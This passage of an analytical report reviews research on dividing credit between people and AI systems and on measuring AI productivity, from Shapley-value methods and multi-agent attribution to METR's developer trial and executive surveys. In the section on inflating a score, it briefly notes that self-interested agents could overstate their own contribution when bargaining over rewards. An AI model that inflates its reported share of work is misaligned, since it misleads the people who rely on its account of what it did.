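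The meaning of "the AI alone" is unclear, since somebody has to tell the AI what to write. If giving that instruction is part of the analyst's job, x is zero and the AI's share is 20. The share also depends on the baseline. If the analyst would otherwise use the rival tool, the report without this AI is worth 90 instead of 60, and the AI's share drops from 30 to 15.

Researchers often don't test the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, pools 1,955 comparisons between a person with AI and a person without. Only 171 of them, about 9%, also tested the AI alone. On average, people did better with AI than without it, by about half a standard deviation. But in those 171 comparisons, the person and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation.

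When two team members produce less together than one of them would alone, the other has a negative marginal contribution. Suppose the analyst alone produces 60, the AI alone 80 and the two together 75. The firm would gain 5 by leaving the analyst out, yet the analyst's Shapley value is (60 − 5)/2 = 27.5, more than a third of the total.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) finds that people's scores rise by 16 to 24 percentage points when they work with AI. It calls this gain synergy, whereas *AutoAnalysis* uses the word only when the pair beats the better of the person and the AI working alone. People gain even on questions the AI cannot answer alone, so an AI with a standalone value of zero can still improve the result. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* concludes that AI substitutes for a person's own problem-solving skill but complements their skill at collaborating, which is separate. If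 so, the same AI could deserve quite different shares of the credit with two analysts who are equally good alone but not equally good at working with it.

### Teams of language models

Teams of AI agents look like an easier case, because software can be run again with a member missing. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this but does not test it. The evaluator replays the recorded run up to the missing agent's first message, replaces that agent with a fixed stand-in, and has the other agents write their remaining messages again. The score of the new result is the value of the smaller team. The stand-in may be silence or an older model, so this method also requires choosing a baseline. An agent that makes results worse can get a negative share.

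The number of reruns grows quickly, since three agents can form 7 teams and ten can form 1,023. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the agents do the estimating instead. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others, and asks for or offers payment based on that. Afterwards, it works out the total reward, estimates how much lower the total would have been without its own work, converts this into a Shapley value and bargains over the split.

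The conversion, as printed, has a flaw. The Shapley formula averages an agent's marginal contributions to groups of every size, but this step uses only the marginal contribution to the full team, so the average is just that number. For the market report, it would give 80 and 40, and the bargaining would have to reduce the total from 120 to 100.

Hua and colleagues ran three tests. In the simplest, one agent pays 1 to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door and collect 10. The Shapley value splits the net gain of 9 equally, so the agent that escapes should hand over 5.5. Agents that couldn't negotiate failed consistently. Agents with only the reasoning before the task cooperated, but the one that reached agreement first often took too much. With the full method, the payoffs came close to an equal split. The second test was a game in which four heroes fight a monster and earn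 more for attacking than for protecting or healing each other. Without the step after the task, the main protector was underpaid by 4.5% at one level of difficulty and 6.3% at another.

The test closest to office work used ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents have roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. The agents built a body-mass calculator and a painting app. The researchers compared each role's reward with a benchmark range based on its code, approved decisions, documents and bug fixes. They describe the alignment as strong, but in their table seven of the twelve rewards fell inside the range. On the calculator, the chief technology officer got 25% for two decisions that the benchmark valued at 5% to 12%. The programmer also got 25%, although it wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and made half the bug fixes, which the benchmark valued at 31% or more.

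Even perfect agreement would have proved little, because the benchmark counts what each role produced and doesn't measure what the software would have been like without that role.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) estimates each agent's share of the credit from a single recorded run. A language model breaks the agents' messages into pieces of content, then traces the pieces that earned marks in the final answer back to the agents that introduced, combined or reworded them. If one agent supplies the key evidence, a second rewords it, and a third writes the answer from the original evidence, the first and third agents get half the credit each. The second gets none, regardless of how much it wrote. One can then use these links to work out which smaller teams would have supported each part of the answer, and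 calculate Shapley values from that.

The first test used 50 medical questions, with three agents working on separate parts of each answer. Scoring all seven possible teams gave exact Shapley values for comparison.

| Method | Rank correlation with exact values | Model calls per question |
|--|--|--|
| All seven teams | 1 | 96 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 0.81 | 14 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 0.58 | 55 |
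| Asking a language model for an overall verdict | 0.48 | 14 |

This is a good result for the resources used, but the problem was of the easiest kind, because Jiang and colleagues designed the task so that the agents' work would not interact. If contributions simply add up, each agent's share of the credit equals its marginal contribution, so removing one agent at a time should have worked almost perfectly. That method did poorly, which suggests that the answers overlapped after all or that the grading was inconsistent. The paper's review of its large errors found examples of both.

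A second test used four workflows in which agents depended on each other, so nobody knew the correct division of credit. The researchers damaged each agent's messages in turn and recorded how far the score dropped. The drops matched the estimated shares well when the damage was moderate or severe (an average correlation of 0.87) and less well when it was slight (0.61). Some agents contributed little content but could make the whole system fail. When two agents supplied the same critical input, removing only one did little harm, as with the substitutes above.

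A single run also cannot show whether the third agent would have found the first agent's evidence on its own, even when it shows that the answer used that evidence.

### Reading the record of a conversation

Researchers can't rerun a person from a saved state, so those studying people and AI together have turned to logs. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, which is meant to identify who decided what the work should be, as well as who carried it out. It treats a goal as an outcome plus a set of requirements that can be checked with a yes or no. For the outcome "a full-day itinerary for Manhattan", a requirement might be a rest stop after lunch.

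CoTrace uses language models to split each message into small actions and label each action as shaping the goal, executing it or neither. It then looks for the earlier actions that led to each requirement. An action has direct influence if it states or changes the requirement, and indirect influence if it only prompts the requirement, as when the AI's draft makes the user realise that something is missing. CoTrace gives each link a strength score and adds up the scores to get each party's contribution in each role. In a manual check of sampled dialogues, the labels were over 90% accurate.

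Kim and colleagues applied this to 638 public chatbot conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models accounted for 11–26% of goal-shaping, depending on the kind of task, and for 96–99% of execution. So an employee who says the AI had only a minor part in deciding what to make and a vendor who says it did nearly all the work could both be telling the truth. The models' share of goal-shaping was smallest for the overall aim and grew as decisions became more detailed.

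None of these percentages is a share of value. In simulated sessions, the number of requirements had essentially no correlation with the quality of the result. The AI's share of the requirements also depends on how people write their prompts, and it rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave vague instructions.

The paper also reports that seeing such an analysis shifted people's perceived contributions by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. This describes one of four ratings, from a study of ten people who had each planned a trip with an AI. They rated both parties' contributions before and after looking at CoTrace's analysis of their own conversation:

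| What participants rated | Average change |
|--|--|
| Their own execution | −1.8 |
| The AI's execution | +0.5 |
| Their own goal-shaping | +0.2 |
| The AI's goal-shaping | −0.4 |

Participants had apparently given themselves too much credit for carrying out the work, and the AI somewhat too little. For goal-shaping, however, the average ratings moved slightly in the person's favour. Individual ratings of the AI's goal-shaping changed by 1.6 points on average, so some people must have raised theirs while others lowered them. That fits poorly with the paper's emphasis on the AI's hidden decisions, although nine of the ten participants said the tool had shown them something they hadn't noticed. The sample was small, with only ten frequent AI users, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have adjusted their ratings towards the numbers on the screen. The study cannot establish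 that the later ratings were more accurate.

An accurate log of AI use does not settle how to divide credit. Two graduate students used CoTrace to review how students had used AI on an assignment. They broadly agreed on the pattern of use, but one reviewer gave one student's work 0 while the other kept the original 100. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that a trace cannot determine whether the AI's influence was legitimate or should reduce someone's professional credit, because that depends on the norms of the setting. The answer would still depend on those norms with more detailed records, such as the provenance ledgers that *CreditMap* proposes.

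### What a writer adds to the model

Someone reading a finished document seldom has the log. In *Value Over Language Model*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) work from the document alone. They compare it with the article a language model writes when given only the headline. The idea comes from a baseball statistic that compares a player with a replacement the team could get cheaply.

A model first lists the facts in the human's article and writes a new article from the headline and that list, so that the comparison never involves the original wording. The researchers then measure how improbable the new text is for a model that knows only the headline, and do the same for the replacement article. If the version with the human's facts is significantly more surprising, they remove some of the facts and repeat the comparison until the difference disappears. The score is

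VOLM = 1 − (facts left at the end ÷ facts at the start)

The median score was 0.7 for 100 news articles written by people and 0.0 for articles the same model had written from the headlines alone. The researchers also had the model turn the human articles into bullet points and back into prose, or translate them into German or Korean and back. The averaged scores stayed close to those for the originals. A detector of AI-written text might well have flagged these versions, although their content came from people.

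In the market report example, this method takes the AI alone as its baseline, so it is meant to isolate the analyst's marginal contribution, the 80. But the score measures surprise, and Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't capture merit or usefulness. An invented statistic would presumably be as hard for the model to predict as a scoop. The researchers also advise against using the score to assess or penalise writers, since people can have unoriginal ideas too.

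The score depends on the model as well. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A current model with web search could probably supply more of the facts, and the same journalist would then score lower for the same article. Text from a different AI model also tended to score as somewhat original when measured with Llama, although no person had added anything.

### How people divide credit unaided

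Most people who divide credit with an AI do so without a formula or log analysis. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers at a large technology company. Half of them, chosen at random, imagined writing a text with an AI system, and the rest imagined writing one with a colleague. They then rated how much authorship credit this partner should get for various contributions, on a scale from −3 (the respondent is the sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

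| What the partner does | AI partner | Human partner |
|--|--|--|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes half of the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Writes all of the text | 2.05 | 2.70 |
| Offers a complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

On average, the AI got less credit than a colleague for 15 of the 17 contributions, and 11 of those gaps were statistically significant. For example, a colleague who wrote half of the text counted as an equal author, while an AI that did the same counted as a secondary one. In the two exceptions, the partner acted without being asked. Those two differences could easily be chance, and so could the gap for new ideas.

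This is evidence of underclaiming, because people gave the same contribution a smaller label when it came from an AI. It is weaker evidence that they misjudged what the AI did, because the scenarios specified the contribution and authorship also implies responsibility. Respondents pointed out that a person has to answer for the text and that writing takes a person effort. Some argued that the AI would have written nothing without somebody's prompt, which amounts to setting its standalone value at zero. Someone with these views could know that the AI wrote half of a report and still leave it off the title page. A manager who reads that title page as a record of who contributed what would then underestimate the AI's contribution.

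Studies of blame support this reading. In four experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake, without saying which member caused it. People assigned the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they had to imagine being that human. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI has less autonomy. If people took credit only to flatter themselves, they would also blame the AI for mistakes.

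### Inflating a score

When money or reputation depends on a contribution score, contributors have a reason to manipulate it. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, shows how this can happen in a neighbouring field, where several participants train a shared model on private data and a scoring method estimates each one's contribution. A single participant could consistently raise its own score by adding small amounts of synthetic data, while the model's accuracy stayed nearly the same. This also changed the honest participants' scores, and standard defences did not catch it.

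The attack has no direct counterpart in an office, where colleagues don't pool training data. The experiments also tested only one manipulator at a time and one family of scoring methods, based on marginal usefulness. Still, in an office too, a score calculated from material the contributor supplies can rise without any improvement in the result.

CoTrace's simulations come close to showing this for AI-assisted work, although nobody in them was trying to cheat. When the assistant had to send a message before each action, its direct contribution to the requirements rose from 24.5% to 42.9%. Since the number of requirements was unrelated to quality, a vendor could make its product look more influential just by having it send more messages. In Shapley-Coop, each agent estimates its own contribution before bargaining over the reward, so a self-interested agent could easily overstate its share.

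Exact Shapley values can reward padding too, although Yang and colleagues argue that they discourage copying because duplicated work gets almost nothing. Suppose a second vendor sells the analyst's firm an exact copy of the AI, and the report is still worth 100. Averaged over the six orders in which the three could join, the analyst gets 73.3 and each AI gets 13.3. The second vendor gets credit of 13.3 for adding nothing, and the original AI's share falls from 30. The firm could remove the copy and see that the report is no worse, but it would see the same if it removed the original.

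## What workers say they gain

Workers can only guess how their work would have gone without AI, but researchers have now checked some of these guesses against a clock.

### Developers who thought they were faster

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers knew their projects very well. On average, they had contributed for five years to a project with over a million lines of code (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

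Each developer listed jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two Anthropic models from that period. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they usually recorded their screens. They completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each.

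| | Effect of AI on time per job |
|--|--|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed that AI cut the time to about 80 minutes, but the job actually took about 119 minutes with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%.

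The developers kept track of their time well. The measured effect comes from the hours they reported for each job, and on the jobs with screen recordings, the recordings gave almost the same slowdown as the reports (25% and 24%). The developers also predicted reasonably well which jobs would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They had some sense of where AI would help, since the slowdown disappeared on the jobs where they expected the largest gains. But they misjudged the average difference AI made, which they had to estimate by imagining the same job done the other way.

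Using AI was optional, so a developer who noticed the slowdown could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues therefore list the developers' over-optimism about AI, which also skewed their estimates, as one likely cause of the slowdown. Other likely causes were the developers' expertise, the size of the projects and the unreliability of the tools, whose suggestions the developers accepted less than 44% of the time.

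The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The models are old, and METR (2026) wrote in February that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, although a follow-up experiment had struggled to measure by how much. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured effect matters more here. METR (2025) considered the evidence for this gap stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, and thought the gap more likely to hold in other settings. The interval for the measured effect almost reaches zero but stays far from the 20% saving that the developers reported.

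Better tools could close such a gap between the time workers think AI saves and the time it actually saves. If AI now cuts the time per job by 20%, a developer who still says 20% is right. But people's estimates have risen too, so the 2025 gap can't be used to correct claims made today.

### Tasks that take a minute

The trial covered specialists doing fairly long jobs. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead studied American adults doing tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. They ran three studies with 2,691 participants in all, and preregistered them by putting their plans on record in advance. The AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a chat box below the answer space.

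In the second study, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take them and how much effort they would need, on a seven-point scale. Then 1,001 people, some of them from the first group, did the tasks, and a randomly chosen subset had to use AI.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|--|--|--|--|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
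| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Reported effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

The measured saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. On the easier version of each task, AI made people about 10 seconds slower.

People accurately predicted how long the task would take them without AI, so nearly all of the error in their time estimates came from underestimating how long it would take with AI. Just writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than the 43.3 seconds they had predicted for the whole task with AI. For effort, they correctly predicted how little the task would take with AI but overestimated how hard it would be without it.

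The large expected saving was also specific to AI. When Yu and colleagues asked about help from a highly intelligent person instead, participants predicted a saving of only about 11 seconds.

Yu and colleagues conclude that using AI makes people's misjudgement of time worse. In their third study, 592 people first did two tasks with AI, two tasks alone or a personality questionnaire, and then chose how to do two more easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

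The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the misjudgement itself. The third study asked participants how much they agreed with a statement, rather than asking for an estimate in seconds, and they still generally agreed that working alone was faster on the easy tasks. The researchers also acknowledge that some people may have carried on as they had begun, since they made their choices immediately after the first tasks.

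The timings generalise poorly to longer work. A prompt that takes 49 seconds to write cancels any saving on a one-minute sum, but it is less than 1% of a two-hour job. An assistant that already has the relevant document open would need less prompting than a separate chat box. The participants were also making predictions, whereas workers usually report on work they have already done. But longer jobs also involve time spent working with the AI, which the participants overlooked. In METR's trial, many hours of experience only moved the developers' estimate from 24% to 20%.

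### What 349 technical workers reported

The most detailed source for claims about recent tools is a survey METR ran between February and April 2026. The 349 respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics, PhD students, founders and managers. METR asked them in several ways how much more value they produced with AI, because it found that different people understood different questions best.

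METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked them to imagine being replaced by people with the same skills but no AI: "how many copies of you would it need to hire?" METR worded a third question, about a fraction of the value, so that the answer should be roughly one divided by the number of months. For example, someone who answered two months to the first question should answer about half to the third.

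The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Asked separately how much longer the tasks would have taken without AI, workers gave a median answer of 3 times. METR had expected speed to exceed value by an even larger margin.

The answers about months and about the fraction of value disagreed noticeably, which is more worrying because METR meant both to measure the same thing. If rewording a question changes the answer, respondents are probably working it out on the spot. A firm that asks only one such question won't see the disagreement.

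The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what developers in METR's trial believed at about that time. They thought AI cut their time per job by 20%, which amounts to working 1.25 times as fast, but they were in fact slower. The survey covered different people and kinds of work, so the trial does not prove its respondents wrong, but it is a reason not to treat their figures as measurements.

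The sample is also weak. METR found people through GitHub (a site where developers share code), academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People with strong views about AI may well have been more likely to finish a long survey on the subject. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each, which may have brought in some less enthusiastic people.

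METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have corrected for the gap found in the trial, and METR leans weakly towards that explanation. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do. The survey results are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

METR also looked at the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could examine, and it judged both claims overstated. It was suspicious of two others because they described AI doing things that seemed beyond current agents. One respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

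This check is more informative about extreme answers than about the median, because the highest figures in any survey will contain an unusual amount of error even if typical answers are about right. Valuable work inside a company may also leave no public trace, though METR could hardly accept that explanation without evidence.

The median participant, however, said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tools do little for them. METR considers this weak evidence. The question was hypothetical, a language model estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location, and some answers exceeded the person's whole estimated pay. The answers could understate the tools' value because most of the value workers produce goes to their employers, or overstate it if people would pay for more pleasant work. The larger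 problem is that someone who wrongly believes AI doubles their output would offer to pay as if it did, so the answers are evidence that people believe the gains they report but cannot confirm that those gains are real.

### More done in the same time

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by an average of 50%, up from 20% a year earlier.

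Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* questionnaire asked staff how Claude affected their productivity. They could answer that they got less done than before, that nothing significant had changed, or that they got more done "in the same time". The options for gains came in bands of 20 percentage points, up to a final band for more than 100%. The question was about speed and volume. It offered six levels of gain but only one of loss, so someone whose output had halved would have chosen the same answer as someone whose output had fallen by 5%.

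Employees also estimated how much of their work with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Their answers averaged 27%, with examples such as interactive dashboards, extra documentation and small repairs that people used to put off. These answers affect how to read the 50% gain. If all the percentages refer to output, an employee who used to produce 100 units now produces 150. Claude would be involved in 59% of that, or about 89 units, and 27% of the 89, or about 24 units, would be new work. New work would then account for about half of the gain, and some of it may be Cadillac tasks.

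Anthropic says a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day roughly corroborates the survey. The rise supports the claim that staff produced more, but the count also includes the new work, and Becker and colleagues point out that developers can split the same work into more pull requests.

The company also doubts that METR's trial applies to its staff, because they say they avoid giving Claude the kinds of task that slowed METR's developers. One engineer doesn't use Claude for jobs that take under ten minutes, which avoids the mistake that Yu and colleagues observed. Choosing tasks well probably raises the gain, but it doesn't prevent people from misjudging the gain, since METR's developers could also choose when to use AI and still misjudged its effect.

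Anthropic acknowledges the survey's other weaknesses. The answers were not anonymous (the form first asks for the employee's name), and all the respondents work for Anthropic, which sells Claude. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Some respondents said that certain tasks took much longer with Claude because they had to clean up its code. METR (2026) raised similar objections to a later staff survey that Anthropic cited in a risk report. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

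### Why people might overestimate

Researchers have several candidate explanations for the gap between felt and measured gains, but have tested them only in part.

People may judge how long a job took by how hard it felt. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), an experiment with 1,237 people, those who used AI reported less effort than those who worked alone, although they took just as long. Some developers in METR's trial also found AI-assisted work easier, while others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards. These findings don't show whether people mistake ease for speed. To test that, researchers would have to vary the effort while holding the time constant, then ask people how long the task had taken.

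People may also forget the time they spend checking AI output. In METR's screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it, or about 15 minutes of a 119-minute job. Their estimate was off by about 39 minutes, so forgetting all of this time would explain less than half of the error. Forgetting the time spent writing prompts would explain some more of it, and on the very short tasks, writing prompts was the larger part of the overhead.

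Some of the checking falls on other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks engineering work. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. A developer could accurately report a personal speed-up and still leave out the hours colleagues spend reviewing the code. None of these studies tested whether people lower their estimates when reminded of the checking.

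Workers may also overestimate their gains because they remember successes more easily than failures. One developer in METR's trial, who was new to a feature of the version-control tool Git, thought AI had saved them three hours. Another wasted at least an hour on AI's attempts before throwing them away. The trial did not test what developers remembered, though. Memory also can't be the whole explanation, because the developers were just as optimistic before they started, and the outside experts, who did none of the work, were even more optimistic. Perhaps people asked about their own gains partly repeat what they already believed about AI.

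Of the possible explanations for the overestimate, METR best tested a change in the mix of tasks. The developers in its trial defined their jobs before each job was randomly assigned to allow AI or not, so they could not swap them for jobs that suited AI. They could still choose how much to do within a job, and they wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, though that difference could be due to chance. But developers who said AI had made their jobs grow were slowed down less than the others, whereas they should have been slowed down more if extra work explained the slowdown. The overestimate therefore arose without much change in the tasks. Survey respondents can change their tasks freely, so they may count hours saved on work of little value as well as misjudge how many hours they saved.

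### Claims that add up to more than the whole

Long before AI assistants, psychologists found that people overestimate their own share of joint work. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) reviews this research. In 1979 Ross and Sicoly asked married couples how much each spouse contributed to activities such as shopping and child care, and the two shares added up to 103% on average. Spouses also overestimated their part in starting arguments and making a mess, so self-flattery doesn't fully explain the result. They seem to have noticed and remembered their own actions better than their partner's.

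When people in a group each estimate their share of the work, their claims can add up to more than 100%, and the excess is larger in bigger groups. Researchers asked people who had written psychology papers in groups of three to six for their shares, and the claims added up to 140% on average. A total above 100% is not always a mistake, since marginal contributions can also add up to more than the whole. To avoid this ambiguity, another experiment used a task where the correct total is 100%. Researchers randomly assigned 339 museum visitors to teams of three or six, and each person squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as many times as possible in a minute. Teams of three claimed 104% of their total squeezes, and teams of six claimed 114%.

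Part of the growth is arithmetic, because if each of n members claims a fair share plus an excess of e, the total is 1 + n·e. The same small exaggeration therefore counts twice in a couple and six times in a team of six. But the excess per person also grew in the handgrip test, from about 1.3 percentage points in the small teams to 2.3 in the large ones. Schroeder's explanation is that thinking about other people's work takes effort, and more effort when there are more of them. People tend to lump their colleagues together as "the rest" and judge their own share by how much work they did, without adjusting enough for the size of the group.

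People overclaim less when they first think about the other members of their group. In the handgrip test, the claims of people in large teams who rated only themselves added up to almost 123%, and asking people to rate their teammates first lowered the claims. They may have just been trimming their numbers to fit 100%, but in an experiment with MBA study groups, students also claimed less after only listing their group's members, without rating them.

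All of these groups consisted of people. If the same bias applies when one member is an AI, workers will tend to give the AI too little credit for the result, even while they overestimate the time it saved them. For example, an analyst might believe that AI cut the time to write a report from five hours to two when the report took four, and also believe that 90% of the report is their own work when the session log shows 70%.

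## What firms report and what their figures show

A chief financial officer (CFO) sees revenue and payroll for the whole company, so a CFO's estimate of what AI has added should be based on more than an employee's sense of time saved. Two large surveys published in 2026 asked executives for such estimates, and press accounts have mixed up the two.

### Finance chiefs who give two answers

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives of American companies, most of them CFOs, around the end of 2025. The team includes Duke finance professor John Graham and economists from the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The executives reported how much AI had changed output per worker, revenue, employment and other measures at their company over the past year. They answered in bands such as "1 to 5%", and the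 researchers replaced each band with its midpoint, here 3%.

On average, the executives reported that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. The researchers also worked out a second figure from the same people's other answers:

implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

For small changes, the implied gain is the change in revenue per worker. If a CFO ticks "1 to 5%" for output per worker but "little to no change" for revenue and employment, the reported gain is 3% and the implied gain is zero. Across the sample, the implied gain averaged 0.6%, a third of the average reported gain.

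Both numbers are CFOs' opinions rather than figures from company accounts. The CFO guesses how much of the firm's revenue growth AI caused, but doesn't supply the growth figure itself. The gap between the two numbers is therefore an inconsistency between two opinions held by the same people, and doesn't test their claims against the accounts. Fortune (2026) wrongly described the implied gains as calculated from "actual revenue and employment data".

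The averages also don't show how few firms reported any gain. According to the paper's *Internet Appendix* (2026), the median reported gain was zero, and at least three quarters of the firms had an implied gain of zero or less.

### Delay, quality or optimism

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delayed revenue and unmeasured improvements in quality. Staff spend time experimenting and learning before the extra sales arrive, and a better service may not bring in more money at first. Graham told Fortune that AI is "not really hitting the top line [revenue] yet in full force".

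The best evidence for a delay is that the gain executives reported for 2025 and the implied gain they expected for 2026 were both about 1.8%. The two also roughly match in all four sectors that the researchers compared. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same people, and someone who overrates AI will also expect the revenue to arrive next year. The executives expected a reported gain of 3.0% for 2026, so the gap between reported and implied gains would stay at 1.2 percentage points. That could happen if AI's benefits kept growing and revenue trailed a year behind, or if the executives remained too optimistic.

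Unmeasured quality looks like the weaker explanation, because some improvements in quality seem to turn into revenue quickly. Firms that invested in AI mainly to improve their products had implied gains about 0.8 points higher in 2025 than firms without that motive, and the difference was about the same for firms that invested mainly to reach and serve customers. Firms that invested to make production more efficient had no extra gain in 2025, although they expected about one point in 2026. If revenue is missing, the gap is more likely to be where AI saves working time. These are correlations among a few hundred firms, so they are only weak evidence.

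The researchers list optimism among the limits of their data. Their appendix shows that the CFOs' past forecasts of revenue, prices, wages and costs came close to what happened, at least when averaged by sector. But that is weak evidence that CFOs can estimate the revenue caused by AI, because companies don't record it as they do those other figures. The developers in METR's trial predicted fairly well which jobs would take longest and still misjudged the difference AI made.

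Asking the same CFOs again after 2026 would help distinguish delay from optimism. The delay explanation gains support if they credit AI with the 1.8% they expected for that year. If they report 0.6% again and move the 1.8% to 2027, optimism becomes the better explanation.

### The survey of 6,000 executives

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. 89% said that AI had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years. This survey is easy to confuse with the smaller one, because the Atlanta Fed took part in both and one of its economists, Brent Meyer, co-wrote both papers. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) calls the larger survey an "Atlanta Federal Reserve study", which could equally describe the smaller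 one.

| | Baslandze and colleagues | Yotzov and colleagues |
|--|--|--|
| Executives | 734 | Nearly 6,000 |
| Countries | US | US, UK, Germany, Australia |
| Period | 2025 | Past three years |
| Main result | Average reported gain of 1.8% in output per worker | 89% report no effect on sales per employee |
| Expectation | 3.0% more output per worker in 2026 | 1.4% higher productivity over three years |

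The average gain of 1.8% that CFOs reported and the finding that 90% of firms see no gain conflict less than they seem to. Sales per employee corresponds to the CFOs' implied gain of 0.6%, not the 1.8% they reported. If 89% of firms gained nothing and the rest gained 5%, the average would be 0.55%, almost the same as the implied gain.

The surveys disagree more about the future. American executives in the larger survey expected AI to add 2.25% to productivity over three years, while the CFOs expected an implied gain of 1.8% in 2026 alone. Executives may not be especially well placed to judge, because those in the larger survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and so must learn most of what they know about its effects from other people in the firm.

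Companies sound more confident about AI in front of investors. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times analysis in which 374 companies in the S&P 500 share index mentioned AI on earnings calls, most of them in entirely positive terms. These companies differ from those in the central bank survey and were answering a different question, but executives have less reason to impress anyone in an unpaid survey than on an earnings call.

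### From writing code to releasing software

A real gain on one task can shrink before it reaches a customer. Software is a good place to study this because GitHub records each stage of the work. A developer saves a set of changes as a "commit", groups commits into a "pull request", and eventually publishes a "release" that people can install.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers who adopted one of three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier, because a developer who seems not to use AI today may be using it privately. They then compared how much each person's weekly output 21 to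 30 weeks after adoption differed from its earlier average.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
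| Releases | +10% | +20% | not counted | 1.3 times |

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reported the study in September 2026. In it, Demirer remarked that developers say they now do a day's work in minutes. The table shows how a developer could truthfully say this while their company released only slightly more software.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that more code is a poor replacement for more reviewing. With human effort held constant, their estimates amount to

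growth at the next stage = [0.75 × (growth at this stage)⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

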